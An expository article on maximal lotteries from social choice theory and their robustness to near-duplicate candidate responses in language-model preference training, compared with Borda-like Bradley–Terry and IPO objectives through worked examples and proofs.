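# Maximal lotteries when candidate responses include near-duplicates

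## What is a maximal lottery, and what is a clone?

A maximal lottery is a voting rule that assigns a probability to each option instead of naming one winner. Kreweras described it in 1965, and Fishburn worked it out in more detail in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) recounts how economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have each rediscovered it since. The rule comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It matters for language models because one method of training them on human preferences is designed to produce a maximal lottery over the texts a model could return. These texts far outnumber the handful of candidates in an election, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and each wording is formally a separate candidate.

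*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes a small experiment that used the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Suppose a model responds to this prompt with one answer about food, one about art, and one about romance that it writes in twenty slightly different wordings. There are then 22 responses but only three answers. If people vote on responses, the romance answer might gain from having twenty entries, lose because its supporters split their votes among them, or do exactly as well as if the model had written it once. The last outcome is the natural one to want. Whether it happens depends on the voting rule and on when two texts count as the same answer.

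### Comparisons, margins and cycles

The voters here are annotators, who see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. Enough of these choices give the share of annotators who prefer y to z for each pair of responses. The margin M(y,z) is that share minus the share who prefer z to y, so it lies between -1 and 1, and M(z,y) is always -M(y,z). If nobody is indifferent, a win rate of 0.64 gives a margin of 0.28. The margin matrix is the table of these margins, with a row and a column for each response. For the 22 responses about Paris, it covers 231 pairs.

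Sometimes the matrix has a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue; the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both red and green by three votes to two.

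There may be no such option. In another of their examples, Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle: two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour a rule picks, two of the three people prefer the same other colour.

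How often this happens depends partly on the number of options. Brandl and colleagues collect evidence that political elections usually have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations with 15 voters, under a distribution of preferences common in political science, in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with fifty. A model has far more than fifty candidate responses, though paraphrases of the same answer hardly count as different positions.

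### The lottery

Let p be a probability distribution over responses. Its expected margin against a fixed response x is the sum, over all responses y, of p(y) × M(y,x). A maximal lottery is a distribution whose expected margin against every response is at least zero. This means that, on average, at least as many annotators prefer a response drawn from p to any fixed rival as prefer the rival. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes maximal lotteries as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners".

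Maximal lotteries can equivalently be defined using a game. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and the second player pays the first the margin of the first's response over the second's. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so neither player can guarantee an average gain. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem then implies that some mixed strategy (a choice made at random with fixed probabilities) guarantees at least breaking even on average. The maximal lotteries are exactly the strategies with this guarantee, so at least one always exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently. The maximal lottery is unique whenever an odd number of voters give strict rankings, and in almost all other cases.

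When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. A bare majority is enough, so blue gets all the probability in the five-person example even though two of the five people rank it last. A rule that picked one of the five at random and returned that person's favourite would instead give red 0.4. The maximal lottery mixes only when the majorities leave no clear winner. For Ana, Bob and Carla, whose three margins are equal, it gives each colour one third.

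The next example has unequal margins. Let a be the food answer, b the art answer and c the romance answer, each in a single wording for now. The annotator population comes from a proof by Procaccia and colleagues. In it, 40% of annotators assign rewards of ln 100, ln 10 and ln 1 to a, b and c respectively, 30% assign ln 10, ln 1 and ln 100, and 30% assign ln 1, ln 100 and ln 10. Annotators choose noisily, and one with reward function r chooses y over z with probability e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)). The response with the higher reward therefore has a 10/11 chance of being chosen when the gap is ln 10, and a 100/101 chance when the gap is ln 100.

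So a wins against b with probability 0.7 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 1/101, or about 0.64. The same sum gives b against c, also 0.64. For c against a it is 0.6 × 10/11 + 0.4 × 1/101, about 0.55. Food beats art, art beats romance, and romance narrowly beats food. The margins, from the unrounded win rates, are these:

| Margin of row over column | a (food) | b (art) | c (romance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (food) | 0 | 0.279 | -0.099 |
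| b (art) | -0.279 | 0 | 0.279 |
| c (romance) | 0.099 | -0.279 | 0 |

A maximal lottery has to satisfy one condition for each possible rival:

- against a: 0.099 p(c) - 0.279 p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: 0.279 p(a) - 0.279 p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: 0.279 p(b) - 0.099 p(a) ≥ 0

The condition for c gives p(b) ≥ 0.355 p(a), the condition for b gives p(a) ≥ p(c), and the condition for a gives 0.355 p(c) ≥ p(b). Combining these yields p(b) ≥ 0.355 p(a) ≥ 0.355 p(c) ≥ p(b), so all three must be equalities. Therefore p(a) = p(c) and p(b) = 0.355 p(a). Since the probabilities sum to one, the lottery is about 0.425 for food, 0.151 for art and 0.425 for romance.

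Each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the *other two* answers: p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = M(b,c) : M(c,a) : M(a,b). Food (a) beats art (b) and loses to romance (c), so the lottery breaks even against food only if p(b) × M(a,b) = p(c) × M(c,a), which pairs the larger margin with the smaller weight. The same balance must hold against art and romance, and only weights in the proportions above satisfy all three conditions.

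Art is in the mixture because it beats romance, the only answer that beats food. Romance beats food only narrowly, so art needs only a small probability. If romance also beat food by 0.279, each answer would get a probability of one third. Romance gets as much probability as food, even though its average win rate is the lowest of the three, because the lottery does not use average win rates.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models usually fit one score per response, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices (the Bradley–Terry model). They then train the model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy (the model that training starts from). Single scores put responses in an order, so they cannot represent a cycle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues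 instead fit a preference model that takes two responses at once. They look for a policy (a distribution over responses) whose output has the highest worst-case probability of being preferred to another policy's output. A win probability is a margin on another scale, so this is the same game. For one prompt, finitely many candidates and no penalty, its solution is the maximal lottery, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem with all texts up to a fixed length as the candidates.

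### Clones

The idea of a clone comes from a school election, which Tideman (1987) describes at the start of *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*. When Nicolaus Tideman was twelve, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he also nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If everyone who voted for either girl ranked the other second, Michelle would have won by 23 votes to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

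Similar candidates also split the vote in adult elections, though less deliberately. In *Obvious Independence of Clones*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022) cite the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, in which the loser of the Republican primary ran again as an independent. He and the Republican nominee together took about three-fifths of the vote, but the Democrat won. The ballots recorded only first choices, so we can't tell whether the two were clones in any exact sense.

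Tideman defines clones using voters' full rankings. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between two of them or level with one of them. He had in mind candidates so close together in some "shared perceptual space" that a voter would see any other candidate as either better than all of them or worse than all of them. Clones need not be interchangeable. In an example from Berker and colleagues with four candidates, all 35 voters rank b and c next to each other, but 22 prefer b to c and 13 prefer c to b.

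From this Tideman derived a test for voting rules. Removing a clone from the ballot should not change whether any outsider wins, or whether some member of the clone set wins. The matching requirement for a rule that returns probabilities is cloning-consistency, which means that adding clones of one response leaves the probability of every other response unchanged. Plurality voting fails, as Michelle found out. Borda's rule, a points system, fails in the opposite direction because it tends to reward clones. Maximal lotteries pass, and they also share probability among the clones by a definite rule.

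That result is about clones in Tideman's sense, a set of responses such that no annotator ranks any other response between two of them. This is a demanding condition for twenty wordings of the same answer. A weaker condition requires only that two responses have equal margins against every response outside the set, in which case they are margin clones. Tideman's clones are always margin clones. If every annotator ranks y and z on the same side of x, then the annotators who prefer y to x are the same ones who prefer z to x, so the margins are equal.

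Margin clones need not be clones by Tideman's definition. Suppose half the annotators rank a long version of the romance answer first, then the food answer, then a short version of the romance answer, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. The food answer comes between the two romance versions in every ranking, so they are not clones by Tideman's definition. Yet each version ties with food, so if food is the only other response, they are margin clones. The matrix does not show that the two halves of the population disagree.

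Under the loosest definition, two responses are clones if they beat exactly the same outsiders by majority. Only the direction of each majority matters, so a win by 51 to 49 counts the same as a win by 90 to 10. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) attribute this definition to a 1996 paper by Laffond, Laine and Laslier.

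The maximal lottery depends only on the margins, so equal margins have the same effect whether they come from adjacent rankings or from disagreements that cancel out. If all the responses in a cluster have the same margin against an outsider x, their joint contribution to the lottery's expected margin against x is that margin times their total probability. For a given total probability, the number of responses and how the probability is divided among them do not affect this contribution.

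Two responses can win and lose against the same outsiders, and so be clones under the loosest definition, yet adding one of them can still change an outsider's probability. In the Paris example, suppose we add a second romance text, c′, and annotators split evenly between c and c′. Both texts lose to art by 0.279, but c′ beats food by 0.279, while c beats it by only 0.099. The maximal lottery now gives one third each to food, art and c′, and zero to c. Art's probability rises from 0.151 to 0.333, even though no annotator has changed their mind about art.

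The loosest notion of a clone would be the right one for a version of the rule that replaces every margin by its sign before computing the lottery. Kreweras and several later authors used this version, as Brandl and colleagues note. It gives food, art and romance a third each before c′ is added, and food and art keep their thirds afterwards. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent training pipelines reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a single majority label. Nash learning on such labels would target the sign version and ignore the size of each majority.

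With ordinary preference probabilities, equal margins are the condition that matters, and they are also easier to check in practice. Annotators seldom rank whole sets of responses, but margins can be estimated from pairwise choices alone. In the population that produced the three-answer lottery, annotators have no fixed rankings, only probabilities of choosing one response over another, so adjacency has no clear meaning. The twenty romance texts meet the equal-margins condition if they all have the same margin against the food answer and all have the same margin against the art answer.

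## How does a maximal lottery divide probability among exact clones?

A maximal lottery gives a cluster of clones the total probability that one member would receive if the other clones were removed. It divides that probability among the members by applying the same rule within the cluster. If a majority of annotators prefers the wording of one of the twenty romance texts to that of each of the others, that text receives the cluster's whole share.

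### The two axioms

Let A be the full set of responses, B a cluster of clones within it, and A′ the set left after removing every member of B except one, c. In the Paris example, B contains every wording of the romance answer, and A′ contains one wording each of the food, art and romance answers. Let f(A) be the set of lotteries that a rule returns for A. A rule can return more than one lottery, for instance when two responses tie.

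In this notation, cloning-consistency requires f(A) and f(A′) to allow the same probabilities for the responses outside B. It does not restrict how probability is divided within B. Brandl and colleagues trace the idea to Arrow and Hurwicz's 1972 work on decisions under ignorance, which predates Tideman's.

Composition-consistency adds the missing condition by means of a product. If p is a lottery on A′ and q is a lottery on B, their product gives

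- p(x) to each response x outside B, and
- p(c) × q(x) to each response x in B.

Composition consistency requires f(A) to be exactly the set of products of a lottery in f(A′) with a lottery in f(B). Since taking the product doesn't change the probabilities of alternatives outside B, every composition-consistent rule is also cloning-consistent.

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition-consistency and population-consistency. Population-consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would each accept a lottery, they also accept it when combined. The proof describes an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and Brandl and Brandt extended the result to finite numbers of voters. Brandl and colleagues also show that, under mild background conditions, no rule that only names a set of winners can be both population-consistent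 and cloning-consistent.

The clone axioms alone do not single out maximal lotteries. Cubing every margin before computing the lottery gives another composition-consistent rule. On the Paris margins, the maximal lottery gives food and romance 0.425 each and art 0.151, while the cubed version gives food and romance 0.489 each and art 0.022. Both rules protect outsiders from clones equally well, but they give a distinct answer different probabilities.

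### Why maximal lotteries satisfy both

Suppose p is maximal on A′ and q is maximal on B. Their product is maximal on A if its expected margin against every response is at least zero.

- Against an outsider x, the clones together contribute p(c) × M(c,x), as c did by itself in A′, so the expected margin is still at least zero.
- Against a clone z, the outsiders contribute what they contributed against c in A′, which is at least zero. The clones contribute p(c) times the expected margin of q against z, which is also at least zero because q is maximal on B.

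Conversely, any maximal lottery on A that gives the cluster a total probability P above zero yields a maximal lottery p on A′. Moving all of P onto c gives p, and dividing the clones' probabilities by P gives q. Against each outsider, p has the same expected margin as the original lottery, which is non-negative because that lottery is maximal. The expected margin of p against c equals the average of the original lottery's expected margins against the clones, weighted by q, because the clones' margins against each other cancel (M(z,w) = -M(w,z)). This average is also non-negative, so p is maximal on A′.

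Any lottery has an expected margin of zero against itself. A maximal lottery must therefore have an expected margin of zero against each response to which it gives positive probability. Since p gives c positive probability, the outsiders' contributions to the expected margin against c, and so against every clone, add up to zero. The original lottery's expected margin against a clone z is then P times the expected margin of q against z. This is at least zero, so q is maximal on B. If P is zero, the original lottery is already maximal on A′ and q can be any lottery on B.

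The argument requires only that the clones have equal margins against each outsider, so both axioms also hold for margin clones, including those in the Paris population. Brandl and colleagues state the axioms for clones in Tideman's sense, but their proof also relies only on these equal margins.

### Cloning the romance answer

We can add a second romance text, c′, with the same margins as c against food and art, and perhaps a third, c″. In every case below, food keeps its probability of 0.425 and art its 0.151.

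| Preferences among the romance texts | c | c′ | c″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% prefer c′ to c | 0 | 0.425 | (absent) |
| c and c′ tie exactly | any share of 0.425 | the rest | (absent) |
| c beats c′, c′ beats c″ and c″ beats c, all by the same margin | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| The same cycle with margins of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02 | 0.170 | 0.085 | 0.170 |

In the first case, c′ gets all the probability assigned to the romance texts because leaving any on c would make the lottery's expected margin against c′ negative. Food and art together have an expected margin of zero against either romance text, so if c kept a probability of 0.1, the lottery's expected margin against c′ would be -0.04 × 0.1. A majority of 51% or 90% would have the same effect as one of 52%.

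A small change of opinion can therefore move a lot of probability within a cluster. If three of 100 annotators switch from c′ to c, a 52–48 lead for c′ becomes a 49–51 deficit, and the whole 0.425 moves to c. The probabilities of food and art do not change.

Each text in the even cycle gets a third of the cluster's share, whether the common margin is 0.02 or 0.5. In the uneven cycle, each text's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, as it was for the three answers.

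Brandl and colleagues cite simulations in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, with up to thirty options and several assumptions about voters' preferences. If preferences over wordings even loosely resemble those in the simulations, most texts in a cluster of twenty would get zero probability, although a mixture of many wordings is possible in principle.

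In these cases, c′ has exactly the same margins against food and art as c. If more people like one wording, it may also do slightly better against the other answers, making the two texts only approximate clones. Copies that do worse are less of a problem. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies a version of the rule for uncertain margins and proves that adding weaker clones does not disturb it. A weaker clone is a copy that matches the original or does worse, such as an old checkpoint of a language model.

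If every response does at least as well against the copy as against c, an ordinary maximal lottery's expected margin against the copy is at least its expected margin against c. The lottery therefore stays maximal when the copy is added with zero probability.

### Why the shares do not follow the votes

Brandl and colleagues illustrate composition-consistency with two clones, b and b′, where two thirds of the voters prefer b. The cluster has a probability of one half, split into one third for b and one sixth for b′. A maximal lottery would instead give b the cluster's entire share. Brandl and Brandt word the example conditionally, saying that these probabilities follow if the rule returns a split of 2/3 to 1/3 when applied to the two clones alone.

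A rule that always divided probability between two responses in proportion to their votes could not be composition-consistent. Suppose 2/3 of annotators rank food first, art second and romance third, and the others rank them in the opposite order. Art and romance are adjacent in every ranking, so they are clones, and food should get 2/3, as it would against either of them alone. But food and art are also adjacent in every ranking. If they are grouped as clones instead, together they get 2/3 against romance, and food gets 2/3 of that, or 4/9.

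The two calculations agree only if food's share s satisfies s = s², so s must be 0 or 1. Brandl and colleagues use this argument to show that if a composition-consistent rule allows at least one mixture that gives two responses positive probability, it must allow every mixture of them.

Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and returns that person's favourite response, does split probability according to votes. It is cloning-consistent, because adding a clone to a cluster doesn't change which annotators have their favourite in it. But it isn't composition-consistent, because annotators whose favourite is outside the cluster have no influence on which clone is returned. Suppose 60% of annotators rank food first, then c′, then c, while 40% rank c first, then c′, then food. Random dictatorship gives food 0.6, c 0.4 and c′ nothing. Between the two romance texts alone, it would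 give c′ 0.6 and c 0.4, so composition-consistency would require 0.24 for c′ and 0.16 for c.

Under a maximal lottery, annotators who dislike the romance answer influence how the model words it. This is not always an advantage, because they can outvote the answer's admirers, who are the people most likely to want it.

### When several lotteries are maximal

Both axioms are about the whole set of maximal lotteries, but a program has to return a single lottery. In a new example, annotators split evenly between a food answer a and an art answer b. Both beat a third answer d, a by 0.2 and b by 0.4. Every lottery that divides all the probability between a and b is then maximal.

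A common way to choose among maximal lotteries is to take the one with the highest Shannon entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). This gives a and b one half each. If b′, an exact copy of b, is added, the same rule gives a, b and b′ one third each, so a's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With twenty copies of b in total, a would get 1/21.

This does not contradict cloning-consistency, because maximal lotteries can give *a* any probability from 0 to 1 both before and after the copying. The copy changes only which of these probabilities the selection method picks.

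Ties within a cluster don't cause this problem. The maximal lottery over the three Paris answers is unique, so the axiom fixes the probabilities of food and art no matter how a program divides romance's 0.425 among the tied romance texts. The problem comes from ties between different answers, which are rare in theory but more likely in small samples. If ten annotators compare two equally popular answers, they split five to five about a quarter of the time.

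No method of choosing a single lottery can be composition-consistent if it treats all annotators alike and all responses alike. When two responses are exactly tied, such a method must give each a probability of 1/2. The argument about food, art and romance rules out any such method because 1/2 does not equal its own square.

Ranked pairs, a voting rule that builds a ranking by confirming the largest majorities first, has a related problem. Its original version, which accepts every option that wins under some way of breaking ties, is not cloning-consistent. Zavist and Tideman fixed this in 1989 by breaking ties according to one fixed voter's ranking. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, prove that the fixed version is also composition-consistent. However, it gives one voter more influence than the others. If the rule instead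 accepts every option that wins with some voter as the tie-breaker, it treats voters equally and stays cloning-consistent, but is no longer composition-consistent.

A program may also choose among equilibria even if its designer didn't pick a method for doing so. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) reports that the algorithms CFR+ and R-NaD reached different equilibria in two small zero-sum games. All equilibria of such a game do equally well against an opponent who plays optimally, but they can differ against one who does not. In each game, the CFR+ solution did better against 17 of 25 deviating opponents, and the R-NaD solution did better against the other eight. In the example with d, putting all the probability on b beats d by 0.4, while putting it all on a beats d by only 0.2.

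### Selection methods and ratings that ignore copies

In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) replace Shannon entropy with affinity entropy, which takes similarity into account. It needs a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair of options. If the score is 1 within clusters and 0 between them, and a parameter has the value they use in their experiments, affinity entropy equals one minus the sum of the squares of each cluster's total probability. It is highest when every cluster has the same total, however the clones divide it. Choosing the maximal lottery with the highest affinity entropy would therefore keep a's probability at one half after b is copied.

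The result depends on where the similarity scores come from. Liu and colleagues compute them from payoffs, so two options count as clones if they do equally well against everything. In the example with d, a and b have different margins against d, so they don't count as clones. Without d, every margin would be zero and a would count as another clone of b. Affinity entropy would then rank all lotteries equally, and restoring a's one half would require similarity scores based on other information, such as the texts themselves, which the method allows.

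Liu and colleagues tested their method on a game in which one player chooses prompts and two others choose language models. They used 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Under Elo, a rating system from chess that fits one score per competitor, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the ranking by 250 copies. Under their method, it stayed first with up to 500 copies. When they used Shannon entropy to select the equilibrium, the copies changed the ranking. The guarantee covers only exact copies.

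The copies in this test were prompts, and researchers disagree about whether a method should ignore copied prompts. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat tasks as voters and AI agents as candidates. They recommend maximal lotteries partly because they resist cloned agents, but they object to ignoring copied tasks, because an evaluator could then no longer repeat a task to give it more weight. The same distinction applies to annotators and responses. An opinion should count for more when ten annotators share it, but a response should not gain weight from being copied ten times, and cloning-consistency protects only against copied responses.

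*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates options without choosing an equilibrium. Each option's rating is its deviation gain, the average amount a player would gain by switching to that option while the others kept to the equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no gain is above zero. The algorithm makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the options that have that gain, and repeats the process for the remaining options until all have ratings. Copying an option repeats a condition the algorithm already had and does not change which gains are possible, so the copy gets the same rating as the original and all other ratings stay the same.

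In the example with d, the deviation ratings are 0 for a and b and -0.4 for d, with or without a copy of b. An older method, Nash averaging, rates each option by its expected margin against the most even equilibrium. It is not clone-invariant when there are ties, although Marris and colleagues describe it as clone-invariant in two-player zero-sum games. Adding a copy of b lowers d's Nash averaging rating from -0.3 to -0.33, because the copy moves the most even equilibrium towards b.

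Ratings also show how narrowly a clone lost. When 52% of annotators prefer c′ to c, the maximal lottery gives c zero probability, but its deviation rating is only -0.04 × 0.425, or -0.017. Food, art and c′ all have a rating of 0, although their probabilities differ. Ties at the top are typical. When Marris and colleagues rated models on the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o shared first place. Ties are acceptable on a leaderboard, but a language model that has to produce text also needs probabilities.

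### Adding copies as a strategy

A cloning-consistent rule would have made Tideman's tactic in his school election useless, but it still leaves open which clone wins. Berker and colleagues show why that matters with an election among a1, a2, b and c:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Here a1 and a2 are clones. The single transferable vote repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. It removes a2 first, then c, and elects a1, although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1. The rule is cloning-consistent, since a1 would also have won without a2, but it is not composition-consistent. A maximal lottery gives b probability one sixth, c one third and the cluster of clones one half. All of the cluster's probability goes to a2.

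Berker and colleagues model this as a game in which candidates decide whether to run. Each wants the winner to be as close to itself as possible, where the distance between two candidates is measured by the size of the smallest set of clones that contains both. Under a cloning-consistent rule, running is always at least as good as withdrawing, whatever the others do. A candidate may still doubt this. In the election above, a1 might fear that c will win if it runs and hope that a2 will win if it withdraws.

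Composition-consistency removes the difficulty because the election can take place in stages. The rule first chooses a cluster, and then the members of that cluster decide whether to run. When a1 decides, its cluster has already won, so the worst result of running is that a2 wins, which is also the best result of withdrawing. Berker and colleagues first defined this kind of protection separately, as obvious independence of clones, and later realised that it was the same as composition-consistency.

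These theorems cover rules without randomness, but a maximal lottery can also be drawn in two stages, first an answer and then a wording. If the lottery over answers is unique, submitting another wording cannot affect the first draw. It can help the submitter only in the second, and only if annotators like the new text at least as much as the existing ones. If answers a and b tie and the program picks the most even lottery, copying helps again, because twenty copies of b reduce a's probability from 1/2 to 1/21.

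The game also assumes that clones are allies. Berker and colleagues point out that two extremists from opposite ends of politics are clones if every voter ranks them in the bottom two places, even though neither would want the other to win. They expect clones to be unusual in political elections but common among AI outputs, because slightly altering a response takes almost no effort.

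## Why do Borda-like scores change when clones are added?

A response's Borda score is an average over many opponents, so it changes when clones change the mix of opponents. In the Paris example, adding one copy of the romance answer moves the top score from food to art. This sensitivity matters for language models because the usual reward model, a Bradley–Terry fit, ranks responses by their Borda scores under idealised conditions. A maximal lottery is unaffected by how many wordings an answer has because it depends only on margins, each of which compares just two responses.

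### The Borda score as a win rate

Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Each voter compares every candidate with two rivals, so C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, or 54%. Ranking candidates by points is therefore the same as ranking them by average win rate.

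For responses, let P(y,z) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z, and let D be the comparison distribution, from which developers draw the responses they show to annotators. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against opponents drawn from D:

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y,z)

A response that meets itself counts as winning half the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if D is uniform, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' individual orderings. Percentiles depend on which other responses are on the list. An annotator who prefers art to romance places art above one romance text when there are three responses, and above twenty when there are 22.

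### Why a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each response a reward r(y) and predicts that annotators choose y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The best rewards are those that make the observed choices most likely. With unlimited data, they minimise the loss

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y,z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The derivative of this loss with respect to r(y) is

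D(y) × Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y,z)].

At the minimum the derivative is zero for every response, so

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The fit reproduces each response's average win rate exactly, though it may be wrong about particular pairs. All responses face the same distribution of opponents, so the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

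Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof, trace the equation back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the result for RLHF while studying "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Their version adds a small penalty on large rewards, because a response that always beat every other one would otherwise get an infinite reward. The penalty does not change the order of the responses.

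The result assumes that the developer knows the win rate for every pair. If different responses are compared with different opponents, the ranking by average win rate can differ from the Bradley–Terry ranking. A good response that annotators see only beside excellent ones has a low average win rate, but a Bradley–Terry fit adjusts for the strength of its opponents. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that missing pairs can cause this difference even when the Bradley–Terry model is true.

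The proof also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models are neural networks that compute all scores from shared parameters, so changing one score usually changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank z above y even though every annotator prefers y. With an unrestricted fit, this never happens.

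### Adding copies of the romance answer

Suppose the comparison distribution is uniform over one food text (a), one art text (b) and k identical romance texts (c). It is easiest to work with total scores, which are the Borda scores multiplied by the number of responses:

- food: 0.50 + 0.64 + 0.45k = 1.14 + 0.45k
- art: 0.36 + 0.50 + 0.64k = 0.86 + 0.64k
- each romance text: 0.55 + 0.36 + 0.50k = 0.91 + 0.50k

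| Romance texts (k) | Food | Art | Each romance text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 4.06 | 3.41 |
| 20 | 10.15 | 13.65 | 10.91 |

Procaccia and colleagues use the first two rows to prove that the standard fit is not robust to clones. Adding a second romance text changes the highest-scoring answer from food to art. The maximal lottery's total for each of the three answers is the same in every row.

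Each extra copy of romance adds 0.64 to art's total but only 0.45 to food's, because these are their win rates against romance. Food starts only 0.09 ahead of art, so the 0.19 difference puts art ahead after one copy. In general, copying a response helps the responses that do best against it. Copying romance does little for its own score, because the copies only tie with each other. Food loses to each copy more often than it wins, so romance passes food at the fifth copy, but it never catches art.

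Copying can help the original much more if annotators agree that the copy is slightly worse. In the election with 23 voters, suppose we add a candidate A′ whom every voter ranks immediately below A. A gains a point from every voter for beating A′ and moves from last place to first, with 43 points to C's 40 and B's 35. This is why people often describe Borda's rule as rewarding clones. With two romance texts, c would take first place from art if more than about 73% of annotators preferred c to c′.

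Adding copies changes the scores only because romance then appears more often in the comparisons. Art overtakes food once romance makes up more than 42.5% of the comparison distribution, and two copies out of four texts make up 50%. If a model wrote romance answers a third of the time but spread them over twenty wordings, the Borda scores of food and art would not change.

The threshold of 42.5% is also romance's probability in the maximal lottery. Against opponents drawn from a maximal lottery, every response in the mixture breaks even on average, so its Borda score is exactly one half. Food and art therefore tie when romance's weight is 42.5%. Art scores higher than food when the weight is above that, and lower when it is below.

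Majority labels make the scores even more sensitive to clones. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Food, art and romance tie under this rule when each has one text, but adding a second romance text puts art clearly first.

### From scores to the trained model

In RLHF, the reward changes the probabilities of the reference policy. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to

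π_ref(y) × e^(β r(y)),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy and β is larger when the penalty for leaving that policy is weaker. Small differences in reward can become large differences in probability.

To see the effect of the rewards alone, suppose the reference policy gives each of the three Paris answers a total probability of one third, however many romance wordings there are. Let β be 10. Solving the equations for the Bradley–Terry rewards, with romance's reward set to zero, gives:

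| Romance texts in the comparisons | Reward: food | Reward: art | Probability: food | Probability: art | Probability: romance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 20 | -0.14 | 0.51 | below 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Adding one romance text to the comparison data changes a model that usually writes about food into one that usually writes about art. If the reference policy also writes romance more often, the copies also make romance more likely after training. With two romance texts and equal reference probabilities for all four texts, romance's total probability is 0.13 instead of 0.07.

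Dropping the Bradley–Terry model does not solve the problem. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses win rates directly. It did so partly because, if y beats z in every comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit needs an infinite gap between their rewards, and the optimal policy then gives z zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. IPO avoids this because a win rate cannot exceed 1.

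IPO maximises the model's win rate against a fixed policy μ, minus a penalty of strength τ for leaving the reference policy. Its solution is proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(Borda(y)/τ),

where the Borda score is the win rate against μ. The score that copies distort is now the training target itself. With τ = 1/40 and μ uniform over the texts, IPO gives almost the same probabilities as the first two rows of the table: food falls from 0.72 to 0.25 and art rises from 0.22 to 0.68.

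In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show that an IPO ranking can depend heavily on how opponents are sampled. For any number of responses above two, they construct preferences with a consistent majority order where changing only the sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last. Adding copies is one way to change that distribution, sometimes unintentionally.

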